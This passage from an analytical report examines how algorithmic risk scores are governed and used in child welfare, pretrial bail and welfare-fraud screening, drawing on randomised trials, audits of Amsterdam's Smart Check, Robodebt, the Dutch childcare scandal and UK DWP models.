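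Some of their evidence does not fully support their conclusion. They quote the county on its three early meetings but leave out the next sentence, which describes the open meetings. They also use the evaluators' list of interviewees as a guide to whom the county had consulted. All eight of their Allegheny documents come from the county or people it commissioned, so they have to take the families' objection from a 2019 study outside their collection. Two of the tool's developers co-wrote that study, so those two knew of the objection by then. A document that does not record what people said at a meeting also cannot prove that nobody raised the point.

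Even so, none of the eight documents shows that families took part in designing the tool, and the county's account of its six meetings does not mention families either.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that racial differences in outcomes shrank after the county introduced the tool and changed related policies, and that the difference in removals may have disappeared. The policy changes may account for some of this reduction. The county also says that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without them.

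This weakens the claim that the tool simply punishes people for being poor. It does not address a parent's objection that the county should not use welfare records to judge families at all, and it is not a substitute for asking parents for their views.

### Detroit and Oakland

Detroit's Project Green Light is a network of cameras that send video from businesses to the police. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police added facial recognition in 2017 under a contract signed without public input or a council vote. Civil rights groups then campaigned against it at several council hearings. In September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one member explained that crime victims wanted the police to have every possible tool.

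Pandey and Saxena think the council turned a charge of racial injustice into a mere difference of preference about public safety. That is a fair criticism of the councillor's answer, which did not address the charge. The hearing is weaker evidence that official records drop demands not to deploy a system, because they rely on a local radio station's report that quotes Petty's objection, and they say the record contains opposition to renewing the contract. The council may have understood the demand and rejected it.

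In 2021, Detroit passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. The ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", or emergencies. Petty objected that the police could define an emergency themselves and get the council's approval in closed session.

Oakland had created a Privacy Advisory Commission earlier, in 2016, after residents campaigned against a surveillance centre at the city's port. Under a later ordinance, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

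Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's better outcome to four conditions:

- The law allowed the city to refuse a technology before any particular proposal arose.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The agency had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- The agency had to report every year.

Allegheny County chose to consult the public, whereas Oakland's council could not lawfully approve a purchase without consultation. Oakland residents had won this requirement through political organising before they had to argue about any single product.

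Pandey and Saxena show that Oakland's residents had stronger rights than Detroit's, but not that those rights changed what the police used. They do not name a technology that the law stopped Oakland from buying. Oakland's commission only makes recommendations, and the council can approve a purchase that the commission opposes. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. Oakland's ordinance also has an emergency exception, which its own campaigners criticised, so the exception alone cannot explain why Detroit fared worse.

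### Who should decide

Elected bodies can weigh the interests of people who never attend a meeting, and voters can remove their members. Detroit's councillors had to consider crime victims as well as the campaigners in front of them. But the people a system affects most may be a small or unpopular minority, and a software contract rarely decides an election. Elected politicians may also not get to vote on a system at all, as happened with Detroit's first facial recognition contract.

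**Expert agencies** can test vehicles, inspect confidential data and hold every company to the same standard, so the British participants wanted them to check manufacturers' evidence. But knowing how quickly a car can stop gives an engineer no special authority on how long it should wait behind a cyclist. Experts may also replace a question about values with one they can measure, and Pandey and Saxena criticise the ethical review in Allegheny for doing this.

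The members of a representative panel, chosen by lottery, have time to learn about a trade-off and don't need to win votes or sales. The panel's main weaknesses are that the organisers choose the experts, graphs and questions, and that nobody can vote the members out.

A random panel can also miss the people most affected. If one adult in 100 had been through a child welfare investigation, a panel of 84 would have about a 43% chance of including none of them. Organisers can recruit such people deliberately, as the British study did with non-drivers, but must then decide which groups deserve extra places.

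Pandey and Saxena want communities to hold authority independent of the agency that runs the system. The people most affected by the system suffer from its mistakes and know things that others get wrong. In the surveys about automated benefit decisions, for example, people who did not claim benefits misjudged what claimants would accept. Some cities already give such people a formal voice, as Amsterdam does through its client council for people on benefits.

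The people affected can have opposing interests. Lowering the threshold for investigating a family leaves fewer children in danger, but it also means more parents are wrongly investigated. Parents can come to a meeting, while young children need someone else to speak for them. Giving authority to "those most affected" still requires somebody to decide how many seats each side gets.

Oakland combines several of these approaches. Volunteers from outside the police review each proposal, the police must justify it, and elected councillors vote. Detroit's council also had the final vote in 2020, but no law required it to weigh an outside body's advice or explain why the benefits justified the harm that Petty described. A rule like Oakland's for child welfare tools would have obliged Allegheny County to answer the families' objection before its tool scored the first call.

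## Field experiments on how officials use scores

Giving the public a say in a score's design matters only if officials act on the score. A judge can read a recommendation to release someone and still require bail, in which case the values that local officials built into the recommendation have no effect on that defendant. Randomised trials can measure how often this happens by giving judges the score in some cases and withholding it in others.

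### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report interim results for 1,891 people arrested in the first year. They believe the trial was the first real-world randomised study of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only if the number was even. The printout gave the three PSA scores, the age and criminal record used to calculate them, and the recommendation from the county's matrix. Only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not choose a case's group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and time in the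 area.

The judge then required either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court. These percentages come from the team's counts:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Defendant missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

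Chance could explain all of these differences. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect on the use of cash bail, of up to about four percentage points in either direction. Cash bail is also an imperfect measure of who went to jail. Some defendants paid it and went home, while others with signature bonds stayed in jail because immigration or other authorities wanted them held.

The score may have affected men and women differently, which the averages don't show. Without the score, the judge required cash bail from 26% of men and 21% of women. With it, the figures were 28% and 16%, so the gap grew from about 5 points to 12. The gap also grew among men and women with similar estimated risks. The score seemed to make the judge stricter mainly with men who were more likely to commit a violent crime, but more lenient with women regardless of risk.

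The PSA's designers left gender out, so if this effect is real, it came from the judge's response to the score. But only 400 of the defendants were women, and the team warns that other factors linked to gender could explain the result. Among men, the gap in cash bail between non-white and white defendants was 4.5 points without the score and 3.3 with it. The team found no significant effect on racial fairness.

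### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

To find out whether the score improved the judge's decisions, researchers have to count the judge's mistakes, but they can see only some of them. They can learn whether someone released without bail offends, but not what someone required to post bail would have done without it, so they can't directly count the needless bail decisions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around this problem. Suppose a trial puts 1,000 defendants in each group, with these hypothetical results:

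| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, did not offend | 600 | 610 |
| Released without bail, offended | 150 | 130 |
| Required to pay bail | 250 | 260 |

The judge with the score released 20 fewer people who went on to offend. Because chance decided who went into each group, about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge with the score released ten more of those people, so ten fewer faced needless bail. That makes 30 fewer mistakes in total, even though nobody knows how many of the 250 or 260 bail decisions were needless.

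No court based its decisions on the score alone, but the researchers know what the county's matrix recommended in every case. In the group without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the matrix recommended cash bail. Their behaviour after release shows how often bail would have been unnecessary. The judge also required bail from 89 people for whom the matrix recommended release. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved without bail, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results of following the matrix.

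The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on missed hearings, new crime or violent crime. Always following the matrix would have led to more needless bail and, for violent crime, more mistakes in total. The team also tested a large language model, which did worse than the judge, though such models have improved greatly since 2024. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data, in which 18% of defendants missed a hearing, so the earlier paper's missed-hearing rates are probably too high.

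These results reflect the county's matrix as well as the PSA. In the group without the score, the matrix recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge required it for 25%. Counting total mistakes also treats needless bail and a new crime as equally bad. Imai and colleagues tried many relative weights for the two kinds of mistake and found that the judge did better than the matrix unless a new crime or missed hearing was counted as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. Officials who hold that view could still defend the stricter matrix.

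### Paper files in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision about release without a hearing. The judges logged into a website to read the charges, a police officer's one- or two-paragraph account, and any criminal records they chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, they also received the PSA.

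The matrices in Utah and Dane County recommended release without cash bail about equally often, but the judges responded very differently:

| | Dane, without score | Dane, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

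When they disagreed with the matrix, the judge in Dane County was usually more lenient and judges in Utah were usually harsher. Utah judges required bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it. Even if local officials had written either matrix with great care, the judges' decisions would still have prevailed in most disagreements.

The score influenced some decisions in both places. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the matrix about six percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but changes towards bail and towards release nearly cancelled out. In Utah, most changes were towards release, and releases without bail rose by about five percentage points. Chance is very unlikely to explain that increase, given nearly 10,000 cases. Utah judges may have relied on the score more because they had not heard from lawyers,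 but the two places also differed in their judges, laws and matrices.

### Risk and the effect of a decision

Like a housing score that ranks people by need, a pretrial risk score does not show how much a decision would change the outcome. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10% and the second's to 35%. If a new arrest counts as one unit of harm and bail as 0.2, the expected harms are:

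| | Release | Bail | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | Bail |
| Second defendant | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55 | Release |

Both defendants would get the same risk score, although bail is worth its cost only for the first. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that take this difference into account. They divide defendants into four types:

- **Safe** defendants would not be arrested again under either decision.
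- **Preventable** defendants would be arrested only if released without bail.
- **Backlash** defendants would be arrested only if the court required bail, perhaps because paying it left them short of money.
- **Hopeless** defendants would be arrested either way.

Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, because each defendant gets only one decision. The researchers can still estimate average results if they know everything that influenced the judge and might also predict a new arrest. That they know all this is more plausible in Utah than in Dane County, because in Utah they had the same files as the judges, including the police accounts.

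Triage scores need more value judgments than risk scores do. Someone has to decide how bad bail is in itself, whether a crime is worse if the court could have prevented it, and how much to regret bail that turns out to have been needless. The team tried many combinations of these value judgments. The worse it assumed bail to be, the better judges did with the PSA, because they required bail less often when they saw it. When the team assumed bail was only slightly bad, judges could do better without the PSA. The trial therefore cannot show whether the PSA helped until someone makes these value judgments. The team has not yet built a triage score that a court could use.

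### How the design of a trial affects the judge

In both analyses, the researchers assume that seeing the score in one case does not affect a judge's decisions in others. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this because people try to be consistent. A judge who sees the score in only half of cases might ignore it altogether to treat everyone the same way.

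They describe three ways in which a trial could change how readily a judge follows the score:

- **Exposure.** The judge follows the score more readily after seeing it in a larger share of cases.
- **Capacity.** The judge follows it less readily if it labels many people high risk, because courts can act on only so many warnings.
- **Trust.** The judge follows it less readily after seeing it make mistakes.

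Suppose a judge starts to follow the score only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows it in half of cases would find no effect, even if showing it in every case would change many decisions. Trial designers could check for this by showing some judges the score in a quarter of cases, others in half and others in all. The Dane County trial could not do this because only one judge took part.

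Raji and Liu base their models on research in psychology and other fields, so the models describe what could have happened in Dane County rather than what did. Imai and colleagues tested whether the judge's decisions depended on how many defendants the judge had received scores for on the previous hearing date, and found no sign of this. But they calculated that their test could reliably detect only a large effect. The test also could not show how the judge would have behaved after seeing a score in every case, because that never happened.

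### Scores in routine use

Observational studies can follow courts and agencies that use a score in every case. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky's courts this way in 2018. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) cites her work among studies showing that the effects of scores can be uneven or smaller than expected. A court may also change its bail rules or staffing when it adopts a score, which makes it hard for observational studies to isolate the score's effect.

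*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) compared 121 counties in eight states and found that child welfare agencies' use of risk tools during investigations reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1%. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. It could mean that agencies wrongly accused fewer families or that they missed more maltreatment, and the number of confirmed findings alone cannot show which.

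Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of staff meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to see why scores often have so little effect. In these meetings, teams decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. The county gave some teams, chosen at random, a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that it would remove the child from home within two years. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings. Teams looked at the score, if they had one, only after discussing the report.

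When the score matched their view, the teams accepted it without question. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but had little use for those in the middle. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, but the teams did not discuss these percentages. A score of 8 meant a risk below 5%. The county had not told staff what risk justified an investigation, so each team had to make that value judgment itself.

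When a score contradicted the teams' view, they usually looked for faults in the tool. They argued that it lacked context and gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors. High scores changed only two decisions, both from closing a report to following it up. The researchers also found no significant link between scores and decisions.

The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a different result from a trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score alongside the usual case records. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment.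 The paper found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

When staff saw the score may explain part of the difference. Douglas County's teams had formed a view before they saw it, whereas Northampton's supervisors received it with the other evidence. Neither trial tested this explanation. The fall in later reports is encouraging, but part of it could be because some children no longer lived with the parents who had been reported.

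### Two ways to read an override

An official overrides a score by deciding against its recommendation. Many people see this as a safeguard because scores leave out important facts. The Douglas County tool did not use anything in the current report, so a new injury could not raise a child's score. In one case, caseworkers said they would investigate whatever the score because a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother. If overrides had been forbidden, they would have had to follow a score that did not account for the injury.

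Some of the Utah figures also fit this view. In the group without the score, 14.0% of people had a new arrest or citation within two years when the matrix would have recommended release but the judge did not release them, compared with 9.8% when the recommendation and the judge's decision were both for release. Judges may have noticed a danger that the PSA missed. But bail may have affected whether people offended, so these rates cannot prove that the judges were right.

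Officials can also use overrides to replace a published value judgment with their own. Utah's matrix recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants, but judges released fewer than a quarter, so a citizen who read the matrix would have been badly mistaken about how the courts treated people. In Douglas County, some caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the tool did not use those records, and they sometimes gave the score less weight because of this misunderstanding.

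Relying on officials' own judgment also carries risks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. In Allegheny County, however, officials' overrides reduced racial disparities compared with following the county's tool strictly.

Whether an override is justified depends on what the official disagrees with. Suppose a defendant's estimated chance of a new arrest is 30% and the matrix recommends release, but the judge requires bail. The judge may know of a recent threat and think the chance is 60%. This is a factual disagreement, and researchers can check whether judges who make such claims are usually right. Or the judge may accept the 30% figure but think it is too high for release. Researchers cannot use arrest data to settle that disagreement, because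 it is about values.

Court data don't show whether a judge overrode the recommendation because they knew something the score missed or because they rejected the matrix's values. If judges had to state their reason, a county could improve the score in the first case and reconsider the matrix in the second. Judges might give a factual reason to hide a disagreement about values, but if their factual claims were often wrong, that would show over time.

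### Effects outside the trials

These trials compare cases decided under the same local rules, with and without a score, so they cannot measure how scores change the rules themselves. For example, a legislature might agree to limit cash bail because it trusts the PSA to identify dangerous defendants. A trial that randomised individual cases would miss the effect of that law, because it would apply equally to both groups, including defendants whose judges never see a score. New Jersey's changes to its gun-case rules, by contrast, could make decisions harsher for defendants whose scores stayed the same.

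The published analyses also cover only part of what happens to defendants. The Dane County researchers left out release conditions such as drug testing and orders to stay away from someone, and neither team measured lost jobs or harm to families. A judge who replaced cash bail with strict monitoring would appear more lenient in these figures, even if the defendant would have preferred bail.

Both teams analysed only each person's first arrest during the study, partly because an earlier decision could influence a later one. This makes the comparison easier to interpret but leaves out one way mistakes can build up. A defendant who misses a hearing gets extra points on the PSA at his next arrest. If the first judge's decision made him more likely to miss it, perhaps because paying bail left him without money for transport, the next judge will see a higher score with no sign of the cause.

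## Audits and investigations of benefit systems in use

Journalists, auditors and courts, rather than randomised trials, provide most of what outsiders know about benefit scores. They usually have to fight for access, but Amsterdam complied immediately when the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked in January 2023 for the code and documents behind Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city did so because it believed the model was fair. Lighthouse then investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. This account draws on their story, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and on the technical analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

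### What Amsterdam wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems with a larger share of them, do better than caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year.

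An earlier Amsterdam system, the Fraud Scorecard, used education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender to assess applicants. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They used 3,400 past investigations to train an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

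More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A score of 0.56 therefore meant a less than 56% chance of a problem. If problems were present in 50% of the training cases and 7% of real applications, and nothing else differed, that score would mean a chance of about 9%. By the threshold formula, investigating at 9% makes sense only if missing a problem is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the aim of investigating fewer people.

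### Choosing how to share the mistakes

The city decided that each group should have the same false positive share, meaning the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that groups should bear this harm equally. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
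|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people with no problem | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did 29% worse than Dutch ones on the city's measure, and 70% worse among people with no problem. The second gap is wider because, as the figures imply, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants had the "investigation-worthy" label, compared with 47% of Dutch ones, so the false alarms fell on a smaller share of them. Even if the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. Equalising the city's measure would spread the burden evenly between groups, but someone with a correct application has more reason to care about the rate among people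 with no problem (the last row).

### Reweighting the data

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

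To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records show problems for 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants. The team could count each Western problem case as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, and do the reverse for cases without problems. Both groups would then appear to have problems half the time. This treats the recorded difference as something the model should not learn, which is sensible if biased investigations produced it, but no one can tell from the records alone whether they did.

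After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as the fairness proofs would predict. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

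### The Participation Council's objection

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's comments, the city used fewer inputs and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

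Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved it, because its members felt so strongly about the benefit system's past. He may have been right, but that doesn't answer the point about proportion. A better answer would have been that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody catches them early. The city could then have debated whether preventing those debts justified the extra suspicion.

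Elected councillors had even less influence. They learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. The council had never decided whether Amsterdam should profile applicants at all, although the city had debated in great detail how to distribute the model's mistakes.

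### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model led to more investigations but was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other people.

A threshold set too low would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal in who was wrongly flagged. Chance may have contributed, since a 22% gap could easily arise by chance if, for example, the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and about 98 of 800 women. De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. But more testing meant more needless investigations, and he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November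 2023. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Because the city had stated its values in advance, including what it would count as failure, it could recognise failure within months and stop the pilot. Publishing those values did not make the model work, and the city applied its standard unevenly. When it dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory, so ending the pilot met only part of its complaint.

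### Rotterdam, childcare benefits and Robodebt

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored people already on welfare and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*, a project based on the city's model. The model had 315 inputs and covered about 30,000 people. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the model ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and that it picked out single mothers with migrant backgrounds. A caseworker's impression of someone could therefore raise that person's chance of being investigated. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

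According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authority adopted a "risk classification model" for childcare benefits in 2013, and the model's self-learning elements built profiles of people supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate claims. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A high score could lead officials to stop a family's payments, and under the strict rules of the time, parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small error. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

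Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts by averaging income, without machine learning. The software divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would assume A$1,000 of income in every fortnight and calculate a debt for the second half of the year. The person then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

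An explainable system can still do enormous harm, as Robodebt did with arithmetic far easier to understand than Smart Check. The crucial value judgment was about the burden of proof. The government treated an average as evidence of a debt and left claimants to correct any error. Dutch parents faced a similar rule about small errors. A bias test on the risk model would have missed that rule because it applied only after the model had flagged someone.

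### The British case for checking claims

Officials who defend these systems point first to the money at stake. *Report on Accounts* (Davies, 2026), the British national auditor's annual review of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), reports that the department overpaid an estimated £9.7 billion in 2025–26, or 6.0% of spending on benefits other than the State Pension. It attributes £6.8 billion of this to fraud. The overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 9.7% to 8.5%, its lowest since the benefit's full rollout.

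Even these totals contain value judgments. The department blames claimants for some errors about their other benefits, although its own records already show those benefits. Davies thinks these errors should count as official ones. Claimants also missed out on £3.7 billion through their own mistakes and another £1.2 billion through official errors. An agency that searches only for overpayments treats them as more important than help people are entitled to but don't receive. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to help but had not applied.

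Since 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which support claimants until their first payment. Staff decide whether to pay the flagged requests. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), argues that the alternative is to demand evidence from everyone. The model finds fraud about three times as often as random checks do, and legitimate claimants whom it flags typically wait one extra day. Staff also receive some low-risk requests and are not told which ones the model flagged, so they have less reason to assume that a request is fraudulent.

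The assessment compares how often the model referred each group to staff and how often staff then refused payment, which the department counts as a correct referral:

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
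| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers a result good when both figures move in the same direction, so it was satisfied with the results for couples. But the model could still wrongly refer couples more often than single claimants, even though it refers couples less often overall. Suppose it referred 100 out of 1,000 single claimants and was right about half of them, wrongly referring 50. On the published ratios, it would refer 83 out of 1,000 couples and be right about only ten, wrongly referring 73.

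Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be referred by mistake. By Amsterdam's measure, that gap is wider than the one that led the city to reweight its model. The DWP had similar kinds of evidence but chose a different standard for acting on it. It saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept its model running, while promising to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

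The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

The fraud totals are also a poor measure of what this model achieves. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. He credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud indirectly.

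### Choosing claims to review

Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct, are done on a much larger scale. By March 2025, about 6,000 staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, according to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*. That is about £500 per review, a far stronger financial case than the advances model has. Reviews can also find that a claimant is receiving too little.

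As IBTimes UK reported in November 2026, the DWP is testing a model that influences who gets one of these reviews, and so who has to produce documents and worry about losing money. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the department already demands documents from claimants with little explanation. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published fairness findings for the new model. Its findings on the advances model do not show whether the new one is fair, because the two are used to detect different problems among different people.

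An MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. In the October 2026 answer published by UK Parliament, the minister gave no figures and replied that no AI model refers claims directly for fraud investigation. That wording leaves out both the advances model and the review test, so an MP who wanted the error rates would have to ask about referrals of any kind.

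### Courts in South Africa, France and Sweden

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to people with almost no income. Under rules from 2022, people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government records. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. It is not possible to tell from these totals how many of the people refused were eligible.

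Two campaigning organisations challenged the rules, and in January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026. The campaigners could win in the High Court without measuring the software's error rates, because the definition of income and the online-only process were written in the regulations.

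In France, the family benefits agency CNAF scores claimants to choose whom to check. Campaigners challenged the scoring in the country's highest administrative court in 2024, arguing that it discriminates against people who are poor or disabled. The case was still under way in June 2025. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias.

Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to choose which claims to check when parents took time off with sick children. In 2024, journalists found that it wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, after the data protection authority began an inquiry.

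### What an auditor needs to see

Someone with only a model can invent a claimant, change one fact at a time and see how the score changes, as the journalists did with Smart Check. This test shows which characteristics the model penalises, but not how many real people have them. To find out whom the system flags, an auditor also needs data on actual claimants. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), journalists obtained Rotterdam's training data only because the city shared it by accident.

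An auditor who wants error rates also needs to know what happened to the people flagged. European data protection law barred Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and returned only totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city, which could in theory have invented the numbers. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals largely matched internal reports.

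A reader who relied only on the city's own description of Smart Check would have been misled. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, its entry for the model in a public register of algorithms, says that Smart Check judges applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The pilot did not support those statements. The entry marks the model as out of use, but the city left the statements in place when it last edited the page in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot.

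The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined classified material on the advances model and concluded that the safeguards were effective. It reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but it cannot publish the evidence. This finding is consistent with the much higher referral rate for non-UK nationals, because other inputs can be linked to nationality. Smart Check did not use nationality either. A claimant can't tell from the IMA's decision which inputs cause the gap or whether the DWP could replace them.

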